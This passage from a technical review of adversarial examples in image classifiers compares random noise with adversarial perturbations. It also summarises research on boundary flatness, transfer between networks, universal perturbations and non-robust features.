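The bound shrinks exponentially as n grows. For a CIFAR-10 image and noise ten times as long as d, it is about one in ten million per trial, so 2,000 trials should find an error for no more than 0.02% of images. The measured figure was about 40%. The results match the theory only in their general pattern, although Sutton and colleagues say that their experiments confirm it. Noise was much less harmful than the attack, but much more harmful than it could be if the boundary were flat and at the recorded distance.

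The attack may be the cause. It computed only one gradient and never corrected its direction, so the nearest error was probably closer than the recorded distance. If the true distance were 60% of the recorded one and the boundary were flat, each random trial at ten times the recorded distance would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, which is enough to explain many of the failures. The boundary might also bend towards the image further out, and we can't tell from these results which happened.

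How much the effects of noise and attacks differ also depends on how close typical images lie to the decision boundary. Sutton and colleagues studied a model in which the images of two classes fill the two halves of an n-dimensional ball. When n is large, nearly all of a half-ball's volume lies within a distance of around 1/√n of its flat face. A random step of fixed length also moves a point towards or away from that face by around 1/√n, so if the two halves touch, noise changes a roughly constant share of the labels however large n is. If there is a fixed gap between the halves, that share falls to zero as n grows, but an attacker still needs a step only slightly longer than half the gap. Noise is therefore harmless only to a classifier that keeps some margin around its images, and testing such a classifier with noise does not reveal its weakness to attacks.

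### Searching a random slice of the input space

A perturbation can be partly random and partly chosen by an attacker. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, drew k random directions in the input space and looked for the shortest combination of them that would change an image's label. When k is 1, the attacker chooses only how far to move forwards or backwards along a random direction, but when k equals n, the dimension of the input space, the attacker can move in any direction.

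For a flat boundary, a perturbation confined to a random k-dimensional subspace can change the score only through the part of w that lies in that subspace. On average, that part has a fraction k/n of the squared length of w, so its length is about √(k/n)‖w‖₂. The distance to the boundary within the subspace is the gap in the score divided by this length, or about √(n/k) times the shortest distance overall.

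An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions thus needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the best one. For an ImageNet photograph, the factor is about 388 with one random direction and about 123 with ten. The 388 is only a typical value, because a single random direction may be almost perpendicular to w, which makes the factor much larger.

Fawzi and his co-authors proved that nearly the same law holds for a curved boundary if the curve is gentle enough. To measure the curvature, they take the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. Let R be the smallest such radius over all points and both sides. The proof requires R to be at least roughly 5n/k times the image's distance from the boundary, or 500 times when k is 1% of n. A smaller k makes this condition stricter because the search has to go further sideways, by a distance s of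 about √(n/k) times the shortest distance to the boundary. Over that distance, a surface of radius R bends away by about s²/(2R).

The theorem assumes a smooth boundary, but a ReLU network's boundary has corners. No ball can touch a corner from the inside, so R is zero and the condition fails. The evidence for these networks therefore has to come from measurement.

Fawzi and his co-authors adapted DeepFool to search inside random slices and ran it on 1,000 images for each of four networks. Two were small LeNets, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, and two were VGG networks for ImageNet. The slices had between a hundredth and a quarter as many dimensions as the full input space. On average, the perturbations were 1.00 to 1.10 times as long as the flat-boundary law predicts.

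Ratios this close to 1 are good evidence that the boundaries are nearly flat near real images. If the boundary curved around the image, a search in a random slice would reach it sooner than the law predicts, and the ratio would be below 1. If the misclassified points lay in small scattered pockets, most slices would miss the nearest ones, and the ratio would be far above 1. In the smallest slices, the perturbations were ten or eleven times as long as the shortest ones, so the boundary must stay nearly flat over about that distance. The small excess over 1 could come from slight curvature or from a search that doesn't quite find the minimum.

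The smallest slices still had about 1,500 dimensions on ImageNet, so these ratios don't test single random directions. They also concern only the boundary, so they can't show that the score is linear. The cube of a linear score is far from linear, but it is zero at the same points as the score and so has the same flat boundary.

The law is a useful guide even when an attacker's directions aren't random. Fawzi and his co-authors built a subspace from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", randomly shifted and resized, with about one dimension for every 228 in the input space. Adding a combination of these words, too faint to see, to a photograph made a network label it "pineapple".

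### Errors in noise predict the distance to the boundary

Adversarial perturbations are not random, but they can still be related to noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that errors in noise and adversarial examples are two signs of the same weakness.

The argument again assumes a flat boundary. If normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel, the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary also has standard deviation σ. The share of noisy copies that cross a boundary at distance d is therefore Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t, so the distance can be calculated from σ and the error rate in noise. If 1% of noisy copies get the wrong label when σ is 0.1, the boundary is 0.23 away. On CIFAR-10, noise at that level has a typical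 length of 5.54, so a typical noisy copy is about 24 times as far from the original image as the nearest error.

Ford and colleagues tested how a network's error rate in noise relates to the distance to the nearest error, using several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they estimated the noise level σ at which the network mislabeled 1% of noisy copies, and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results lay close to the line that a flat decision boundary predicts. The adversarially trained network departed most from the line, with errors further away than its performance in noise implied. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are about as close as we should expect, given how often the networks fail in noise, and that strange decision boundaries aren't needed to explain them.

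One of their ImageNet examples shows that the rule can work well for a particular wrong label but mislead about the nearest error. At σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. If the boundary were flat, the nearest "poodle" image would be 0.246 away. PGD found one at 0.189, although the noisy copies were typically 31.4 away. When PGD could target any wrong label, it found an image only 0.024 away that the network labelled an indri, a kind of lemur. A tester who had looked only at the poodle errors would have overestimated the distance to the nearest error tenfold.

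Sutton and colleagues argue that random sampling is a poor way to find adversarial weakness, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the input dimension n. Their argument is compatible with Ford's results because the noise levels differ. The exponential bound applies when the length of the noise is a fixed multiple of the distance to the boundary. Ford and colleagues used noise whose length grows with √n, which keeps the error rate the same at any n if the boundary is flat. The tester can then use errors much further away to infer the distance to the boundary, without ever sampling an adversarial example.

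A second result needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. Ford and colleagues used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to show that if a network mislabels a given share of an image's noisy copies, then at least half of the copies lie within a certain distance of an error. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.23, the same as before. This is an upper limit that a flat boundary reaches, and any other shape with the same error rate puts the typical noisy copy at least as close to an error.

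This result casts doubt on the claim that linearity causes adversarial examples. Among all classifiers with a given error rate in noise, those with flat boundaries are the most robust to small perturbations of noisy images. Errors in noise, together with high dimension, are enough to put adversarial examples near noisy images, whether or not the network is nearly linear. The theorem does not extend to the original image, which sits at the centre of the noise and could in principle be far from any error, so for original images the argument relies on the measured flatness of the boundary.

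Adversarial training on MNIST produced an exception to the rule linking noise to distance. Ford and colleagues tested the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. In noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When noise turned pixels black or white at random, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. The resistant network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which erases small changes but not large ones. Rounding is far from linear, so the rule does not hold.

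In other cases, the link between robustness to noise and robustness to adversarial perturbations held well enough for Ford and colleagues to recommend testing defences on noisy images. They tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that had appeared to work only because they deprived attackers of useful gradients. None of these defences improved accuracy on noisy images.

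### Training on noise

The √n comparison suggests that training on noise won't protect a network much against adversarial perturbations of the same size. On MNIST, noise of ±0.25 typically moves a linear score only 1/28 as far as FGSM does with the same budget. To move the score as far as FGSM, the noise would have to change each pixel by about 7, which is seven times the range from black to white.

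As a control for adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on MNIST with different kinds of altered images and then attacked each network with FGSM.

| Training images | Error rate under FGSM |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.4% |
| Each pixel raised or lowered by ε at random | 86.2% |
| Each pixel changed by a random amount up to ε | 90.4% |
| Unaltered and FGSM images | 17.9% |

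Training on random noise made almost no difference to the networks' resistance to adversarial examples, and they were still about 97% confident in their wrong answers. Goodfellow and his co-authors point out that random noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction. It often leaves the loss unchanged or even lowers it, so the network trains on easier examples than adversarial training would supply.

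Later experiments trained networks on stronger noise and reached different results about how much it helps. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though adversarial training did more. Adversarial training also improved accuracy on noisy images. On one set of CIFAR-10 images with speckle noise, an ordinary network scored 62.8%, an adversarially trained one 81.8%, and one trained on mild Gaussian noise 91.1%. But both methods lowered accuracy on the images with the most severe change of contrast, where the ordinary network scored 85.7%, the adversarially trained one 55.3%, and the one trained on noise 19.4%.

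Sutton and colleagues found little or no benefit from training with noise. They tested nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For the median pair, their attack could change the label of 90.0% of test images without noise training and 95.3% after training with noise of up to 0.1 per pixel. Stronger noise reduced accuracy. Some of the disagreement with Ford and colleagues probably comes from what each group counted. Sutton's attack could use any step up to a Euclidean length of 5, whereas Ford and colleagues looked for errors within a length of 1. If training on noise moved the nearest error from 0.2 to 0.4, only Ford's measurements would show the improvement. Sutton and colleagues also found that the average adversarial perturbation grew with stronger training noise, but they suspect this is because the less accurate networks already mislabelled the most fragile images, which then dropped out of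 the average.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, report a much larger benefit on an artificial visual task. They trained on an almost unlimited supply of images. Adversarial errors fell by 90% when they allowed only perturbed images that the task itself could have produced, and training on Gaussian noise had a similar effect. The remaining errors lay mostly near the true border between the classes, where people also find the images hard to classify.

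The amount of training data may explain why noise helped so much more there. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with added noise of standard deviation 0.15. It classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images. The network had largely memorised its training set, so it still made many errors in noise. By their argument, it must therefore have had adversarial examples close by. If more training images would close that gap, noise training might work better on photographs too, but none of these experiments tested this.

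### Noise as the whole input

The experiments so far add noise to a picture that still has a correct label. Researchers have also tested networks on pure noise. No class is correct for such an input, so a classifier with ten classes should give each a probability of about 10%.

Goodfellow and his co-authors drew every pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 50%.

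| Classifier | Trained on | Errors on pure noise | Average confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0% | – |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

A radial basis function network scores an input by its distance from stored centres, so its confidence is low when the input is far from all of them. The other classifiers contain linear parts, and their scores can keep growing as the input moves away from the training data. Their errors were also uneven across classes. For example, the MNIST maxout network labelled 45.3% of its false positives as 5 and none as 8.

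These results are consistent with the finding that networks tolerate noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 barely affected the networks of Szegedy and colleagues. At a standard deviation of 1, the level used here, even a real digit kept its correct label only about half the time.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this overconfidence follows from piecewise linearity. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outwards along a straight line. The network has finitely many linear regions, and each is convex, so the line can't return to a region after leaving it. The line therefore eventually stays in one region, where the network computes αAx + b. The differences between the logits then grow linearly with α, and softmax pushes the probability of the leading class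 towards 1. This happens for almost every starting input, as long as no region gives two classes identical rows of A.

In the two-input network, scaling up an input can make the network very confident, but not in every direction. Let f be the "pig" logit and let the "airliner" logit always be 1. At (1, 0.5), f is 0.5 and the network gives "pig" a probability of 38%. Doubling the input to (2, 1) raises f to 3 and the probability to 88%. At (4, 2), f is 8 and the probability is 99.9%. Moving outwards from (−1, 0) has no such effect, because both units are off and f stays at 0. Both classes have the row (0, 0) there, so "airliner" stays at 73% however far the input goes. Hein and colleagues think it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would have identical rows in all its outer regions.

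This theorem concerns inputs far from the data, so it doesn't show how nearly linear a network is over the short distance an attack moves an input. It doesn't apply directly to images either, because pixel values can't go above 1. About two thirds of the values in Goodfellow's MNIST noise fell outside 0 to 1.

Hein and colleagues tested noise within the valid pixel range, which they blurred slightly and stretched to full contrast. An ordinary MNIST network had an average confidence of 46% on this noise and 99% on real digits. For CIFAR-10 the figures were 83% and 95%. They then multiplied uniform random noise by a constant, as in their proof. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. When they clipped the enlarged values to the valid range, nearly all the images still got a confidence above 95%, so valid images can also cause the problem.

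Training can reduce this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues took noise images, used PGD to find nearby versions that made the network more confident, and trained it to have low confidence on them. On CIFAR-10, average confidence on noise fell from 83% to 10%, and the error rate on real photographs didn't rise. Multiplying the noise by a larger factor, typically about 45, still raised confidence to 99.9%, as the theorem implies. The training also lowered average confidence on adversarial photographs from 100% to 63%, although it didn't include any adversarial photographs.

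## Experiments on whether perturbations work on other networks

Perturbations that disrupt a network far more than noise does may still work only because of that network's quirks, so researchers also test them on separately trained networks.

Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves to train the three networks from their noise comparison. They trained a small network (two hidden layers of 100 units each) and a larger one (layers of 123 and 456 units) on the first half, and another network of the small design on the second half. They then tested the smallest perturbations they had found for each network on the other two. They repeated the test after lengthening every perturbation from a root-mean-square change of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, without changing its direction. The table gives the share of digits each network got wrong.

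| Perturbation made for | Size | Small, first half | Larger, first half | Small, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, first half | 0.06 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Larger, first half | 0.06 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Small, second half | 0.06 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Small, first half | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Larger, first half | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Small, second half | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |

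Noise of either size left every network's error rate below 3%. The smallest perturbations transferred weakly because each one stopped just past the decision boundary of the network it was made for, and another network's boundary may lie slightly further out. Lengthening the perturbations made them transfer much better.

The training images mattered more than the design. At 0.1, perturbations made for one of the two networks that had learned from the same half almost always worked on the other, although one network was much larger. Between the two networks that had the same design but had learned from different halves, perturbations worked on only 43% of digits in one direction and 27% in the other. So part of each perturbation reflected the particular sample of digits, but much of it did not.

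All three networks used sigmoid units, so transfer doesn't depend on strict piecewise linearity. Goodfellow and colleagues also found transfer in maxout networks. They averaged the outputs of twelve MNIST networks that differed only in their random seeds. When they attacked just one of the networks, the average still got 87.9% of the digits wrong, almost as many as when they attacked all twelve together.

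### The linear explanation of transfer

A perturbation that fools one linear classifier should also fool any other whose weights point in roughly the same direction. Goodfellow and his co-authors explained why perturbations transfer between deep networks by supposing that the networks all resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same training images. Because learning algorithms generalise, training that classifier on different subsets of the data gives similar weights, so perturbations in similar directions fool it.

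If this is right, a linear classifier should often choose the same wrong label as a deep network. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a maxout network on MNIST and gave the digits it mislabelled to softmax regression and to a radial basis function network. Softmax regression chose the maxout network's label for 54.6% of them, and the radial basis network for 16.0%. Much of this difference came from the radial basis network making fewer mistakes on these digits. Among the digits that each classifier also mislabelled, softmax regression agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the radial basis network 54.3%.

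A random choice among the nine wrong labels would agree 11% of the time, but mistakes about digits aren't random. Almost any classifier is more likely to mistake a damaged 4 for a 9 than for a 0, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the 84.6% comes from resemblances between digits. The radial basis network, which could have served as a nonlinear comparison, agreed with softmax regression 53.6% of the time, and Goodfellow and his co-authors took this as a sign that it also behaves partly linearly. That reading makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because agreement with a nonlinear classifier then also counts as evidence for it.

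The figures also imply that softmax regression correctly labelled about 35% of the examples that the maxout network got wrong. Goodfellow and his co-authors acknowledged that their hypothesis doesn't explain all of the network's mistakes, or even all of those that transfer. The hypothesis is also less plausible for photographs. Karpathy's linear classifiers for ImageNet were nearly always wrong, so an accurate ImageNet network must differ greatly from them. Yet perturbations transfer between ImageNet networks too.

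*Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, mentions a finding that different ImageNet networks do not have similar weights. This is limited evidence against the linear explanation, which only requires the networks' input gradients to be similar, because two networks can compute nearly the same function with very different weights.

### How many directions networks share

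Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted the mutually perpendicular directions in which an attacker can fool a network. For a linear score, if the boundary is at distance d and the attacker can move a distance ε, there are up to ε²/d² such directions, rounded down. If d is 1 and ε is 5, for example, there are 25. Each makes the same angle with the gradient, and moving along it changes the score by a fifth as much as moving the same distance along the gradient, which is just enough to reach the boundary. The count therefore depends on how far the attacker can move as well as on the network.

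Tramèr and colleagues used this construction on ReLU networks trained on MNIST, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean norm of 5, or about 0.18 per pixel. On a fully connected network, they found 44 directions that fooled it for the average digit, and 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper network. Random combinations of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. On a convolutional network, they found 15 directions for the average digit, and only about two of these also fooled a second convolutional network, although random combinations still fooled the second network 63% of the time.

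These broad sets of harmful directions are hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, scattered pockets. Tramèr and colleagues also took the success of a method based on one gradient as evidence that networks behave too linearly. They then tried a method that also used second derivatives on a network with smooth tanh units, but it found no additional directions. The second derivatives were small, and the best step almost followed the gradient.

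They also measured the distance between the boundaries of different classifiers. Along the direction of a one-step attack, the average digit was 1.64 from its own network's boundary, and a second network's boundary was on average only 0.32 nearer or further. A perturbation that goes modestly past the first boundary will therefore usually cross the second, which fits the effect of lengthening the perturbations in 2013. Adversarial training of the second network widened the gap to 0.63, which is still far too small to keep a perturbation of length 5 from crossing both boundaries.

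For most pairs of classifiers, the boundaries were also close together in random directions and in the direction of the nearest digit of another class. Adversarial perturbations may therefore transfer because classifiers that learn the same task have similar boundaries in general, not only in adversarial directions.

In an experiment that bears directly on piecewise linearity, they searched for adversarial perturbations that stay inside the original image's linear region. On one network the search succeeded for 93% of test digits, but only 17% of the perturbations transferred, compared with 95% for ordinary one-step attacks. On another network the search found no such perturbation for any digit within the budget of 5, although the one-step attack always succeeded. So the attacks that transfer well don't depend on a single region's formula, and a network can be vulnerable even if the original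 image's region contains no adversarial examples. But the low transfer rate may have a simpler cause, because a search confined to one region tends to find smaller perturbations, which barely cross the first network's decision boundary.

### Perturbations from linear classifiers

If deep networks resemble linear classifiers, perturbations made without any deep network should fool them. Tramèr and colleagues shifted MNIST 3s and 7s a distance of 4 along the line between the average 3 and the average 7. This cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network's accuracy fell only from 99.9% to 76%.

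Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) got a less favourable result in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*. They trained 50 neural networks and 50 linear support vector machines, each on 10,000 random MNIST digits, and attacked them in the max norm. Perturbations made for one support vector machine fooled the others, and those made for one network fooled the other networks. The networks' perturbations also fooled support vector machines much better than noise did, but perturbations made for support vector machines were only slightly better than noise at fooling networks.

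The 2013 experiments suggest that how well perturbations work on other networks depends heavily on which linear classifier the attacker uses. Szegedy and colleagues made perturbations for three softmax classifiers with different penalties on large weights and tried them on sigmoid networks. Perturbations of size 0.062 from the classifier with the weakest penalty caused errors on 2% to 4% of digits, while perturbations of size 0.14 from the one with the strongest penalty caused errors on 47% to 48%. Noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 5%. A strong penalty tends to produce smooth weights that follow the difference between the average images, a direction that Tramèr and colleagues found to be harmful. But the perturbations also differed in size, so we can't tell how much of the difference in error rates was due to their direction.

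Charles and colleagues also proved that linear classifiers must share harmful directions. Suppose a flat boundary can separate the training images xᵢ, with labels yᵢ of 1 or −1. The support vector machine with the widest gap has a weight vector of the form

w\* = α₁y₁x₁ + … + α_N y_N x_N,

where no αᵢ is negative and the products αᵢyᵢ sum to zero. Let w and b be the weights and bias of any other linear classifier that labels every training image correctly. Then

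w·w\* = α₁y₁(w·x₁ + b) + … + α_N y_N(w·x_N + b),

because the terms in b cancel. Each yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is positive, so the whole sum is too. Moving an image against w\* therefore lowers the score of every such classifier, however its trainer chose the weights. Charles and colleagues extended this to classifiers that make some mistakes and learn from separate random samples. With high probability, a single direction works against both classifiers on most of the training images, provided that each is confidently right often enough.

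They proved a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two classes and no negative weights in the output layer. In such a network, the set of inputs labelled −1 is convex. The direction from any training image labelled −1 to any training image labelled 1 works against every such network that fits the training data, because a straight path in that direction must eventually leave the convex set, wherever in the set it starts.

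These theorems put no limit on how much the image has to change. Turning a 3 into a 7 would satisfy them, so they explain why classifiers share directions but not why small steps along those directions are enough. Most real networks also have negative output weights.

Transfer can also fail completely. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier on images of 3s and 7s, and more than 60% of perturbations transferred between them. They then changed two central pixels in every image to have opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A quadratic classifier can detect this difference by multiplying the two values, but a linear one can't. Small perturbations still fooled each classifier, but those made for one didn't fool the other. This suggests that perturbations transfer only between models that rely on similar patterns in the data.

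### One perturbation for most images

A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so a perturbation that raises one class's score on one image raises it by the same amount on every image. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2014 that perturbations should therefore generalise across images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found strong examples of such perturbations on ImageNet. They went through 10,000 training photographs one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change a photograph's label, they used DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would, added it, and cut the total back to the size limit.

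A single perturbation with a max-norm of at most 10 brightness levels out of 255 changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network. Even a perturbation computed from 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

Perturbations computed for one network also worked on others in tests of six networks. The one computed for VGG-19 changed between 54% and 74% of the labels given by each of the other five. GoogLeNet's transferred least well, but still changed 39% to 46%. Most of the altered photographs received one of a few dominant labels, as one would expect if the perturbation mainly raised the scores of a few classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the input space. Training a network further on such perturbations helped only a little, as a newly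 computed one still changed 76% of the retrained network's labels, down from 94%.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, studied how such directions affect ordinary classification. They found the directions in which a network's decision boundary bends most, on average over many images, and recorded the class scores as they moved images along them. In one CIFAR-10 network, adding a faint pattern of diamond stripes to almost any image made the network label it a frog. The frog score followed a curve of nearly the same shape for every image as they moved it along this direction.

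Jetley and colleagues then kept only the images' components along chosen directions. A few of the most curved directions often preserved most of a network's accuracy, while the flattest contributed very little. Adversarial perturbations lay mostly along the directions that mattered for accuracy. When they restricted DeepFool to the other directions, it needed much larger perturbations.

So a defence can't simply delete the vulnerable directions. Jetley and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs from 227 pixels a side to 100, then enlarged them again before giving them to the network AlexNet. Perturbations made for the original network changed only 42% of labels instead of all of them, but accuracy fell from about 58% to 48%. Perturbations ten times as long were still hard to see and changed 88% of labels.

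These results support shared directions but not a strictly linear score. The scores often rose whether Jetley and colleagues added a pattern or subtracted it, whereas a linear score that rises when a pattern is added must fall when it is subtracted.

### Perturbations as fragile class information

None of these experiments shows why networks come to rely on such directions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the directions carry real information about the class. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. For an image x with label y, which is either 1 or −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is positive, so that f tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker perturbs each image to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A useful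 feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use non-robust features as readily as robust ones, such as the shape of an ear.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a wrong target class for each training picture and use PGD, with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, to perturb the picture towards that class.
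3. Give the perturbed picture the target class as its label. A picture of a cat might now have the label "deer", though it still looks like a cat.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels, and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

They chose the targets either at random or by always moving to the next class in the list. They also repeated the experiment on ImageNet photographs sorted into nine groups of animals. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images.

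| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%. The last row is the most striking because the visible content consistently points to the wrong answer. A network that had learned from the cats' shapes would call every new cat a deer. To do as well as it did, the new network must have learned something from the perturbations that also helps it recognise real deer.

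This result is evidence against the view that all adversarial perturbations come from overfitting. Tanay and colleagues made a digit classifier vulnerable by tilting its decision boundary towards the blank border of the image. A network trained on perturbations of that border would learn nothing about real digits.

The account also explains transfer, because networks trained on similar data will learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the "next class" pictures, which they had made with a ResNet-50. Designs that learned more from these pictures were also more vulnerable to perturbations transferred from the ResNet-50. The account predicts this pattern, though five designs are a small sample.

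### Replies and later tests

Some critics asked whether the new networks had learned from fragile features, since a perturbation might also add a little of the target class's visible, robust features. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small part of the accuracy with random targets. With "next class" targets, the original robust features push a network toward the wrong answer.

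Preetum Nakkiran raised a different objection by constructing adversarial perturbations that don't transfer to other networks. A new network trained on them also learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such perturbations exist and claim only that fragile features are one source of vulnerability.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) successfully repeated both experiments and then tried to measure how common each kind of perturbation is. For every network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting weights. They concluded that a perturbation used features of the data if it changed the average output of these four networks about as much as a real change of class would. If it hardly changed their output, they called it an "adversarial bug" of the attacked network.

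On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of successful perturbations were bugs at small budgets, but most used shared features at larger ones. Crawford and colleagues also found that the bugs were fragile. When they applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training to the perturbed images, ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, whereas 86% of the examples designed not to transfer went back to the correct label.

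Their measure relies on the assumption that whatever similar networks share comes from the data. But networks with the same design might also share weaknesses that come from the design, and the measure would count these as features.

Other replies accept that the features exist but dispute what they are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless patterns in the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether a network can learn good general-purpose representations from non-robust features alone. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), the 2023 paper found that these features help only when the network trains on labels, and don't carry over to other ways of learning. This limits how "real" the features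 are, but they can still explain transfer between ordinary classifiers, which do train on labels.

*Natural Jammers* also looks for harm from fragile features when there is no attacker. It finds a set of unaltered test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary networks' errors to non-robust features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the account from everyday photographs to medical images.

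### Fragile features and linearity

The linear explanation and the features account are compatible descriptions of how an attack works. Suppose each of 1,000 pixels is on average 0.01 brighter than mid-grey in one class and 0.01 darker in the other, with independent random variation of standard deviation 0.1. A single pixel identifies the class correctly only 54% of the time. A linear classifier that adds up all 1,000 pixels is right 99.9% of the time, because the small differences accumulate faster than the random variation. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.02 toward the other class's average, each class takes on the other's distribution, and the classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time.

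Here the perturbation works through a high-dimensional dot product, as Goodfellow and his co-authors said, but it also carries real class information, so a new classifier could learn the correct rule from the perturbed, relabelled images. The relabelling experiment therefore doesn't count against linearity. Ilyas and colleagues illustrate their own theory with two normally distributed classes for which the best classifier is linear. They prove that, for a given total variance, this classifier is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in every direction.

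The two accounts disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Goodfellow et al. blamed the nearly linear design of networks, which implies that sufficiently nonlinear ones could resist attack. Ilyas et al. blame fragile features in the data and training that rewards networks for using them. They also object that some adversarial examples violate local linearity and that less linear classifiers are not more robust.

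They also rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network still predicted the label. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images kept 48% accuracy against perturbations of Euclidean norm up to 0.25, compared with 4% for one trained on the original images and 82% for an adversarially trained one. The linear explanation alone doesn't predict this improvement from changing only the images. But when Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with much larger perturbations, of max norm up to 8/255, the network kept only 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% with adversarial training. They found that the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features, so the experiment had not fully separated the data's contribution from the network's.

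## Proofs about networks with random and trained weights

Experiments on trained networks can't easily separate the data's contribution to adversarial examples from the network's. Theorists can remove the data's contribution by studying networks with random weights, which haven't been trained.

Ordinary training starts from random weights, which also make proofs feasible because sums of independent random numbers behave predictably. If almost every choice of weights produces adversarial examples, training has to reach unusual weights to avoid them. A random network's outputs have no correct labels to compare against, so in these theorems a perturbation is adversarial if it is much shorter than the input and changes the sign of the network's single output.

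The random-weight theorems below concern fully connected networks with independent, normally distributed weights. If the input x has n values of typical size 1, its Euclidean length ‖x‖ is √n. For such an input, a perturbation of length 1 is 3.6% of ‖x‖ when n = 784 and 0.26% when n = 150,528.

### Layers that narrow

Other theorems prove that every classifier has adversarial examples on certain kinds of data. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, wanted an explanation that also works where a robust classifier exists, since people recognise images without being fooled in this way. They studied ReLU networks in which each layer has far fewer units than the one before. For any fixed input, they proved that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, almost always changes the output's sign within a distance of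 about ‖x‖/√n. (The exact theorem allows an extra factor that grows with the logarithm of n.)

The proof shows that the output starts small and that its gradient stays above a minimum size along the attack's path. With the input scaled to length √n, the output is at most about √(log n). Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by each layer's matrix in turn, and a random matrix with many more columns than rows can't shrink a vector passing backwards through it by more than a constant factor. This remains true if ReLUs delete most of the columns, as long as a fixed share remains. Very few of the units that were clearly on can switch off over the distance the attack travels, so enough columns always remain. The output therefore falls at or above a fixed rate until it crosses zero.

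This proof explains why attacks that keep recomputing the gradient succeed. It doesn't show that the network is nearly linear, because it doesn't require the gradient to keep its direction.

Daniely and Schacham also trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They scaled each image vector to length 28, so the theory for random weights suggests an adversarial example at a distance of about 1. For most of the 1,000 digits tested, gradient descent found one within a few units.

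### One step through one hidden layer

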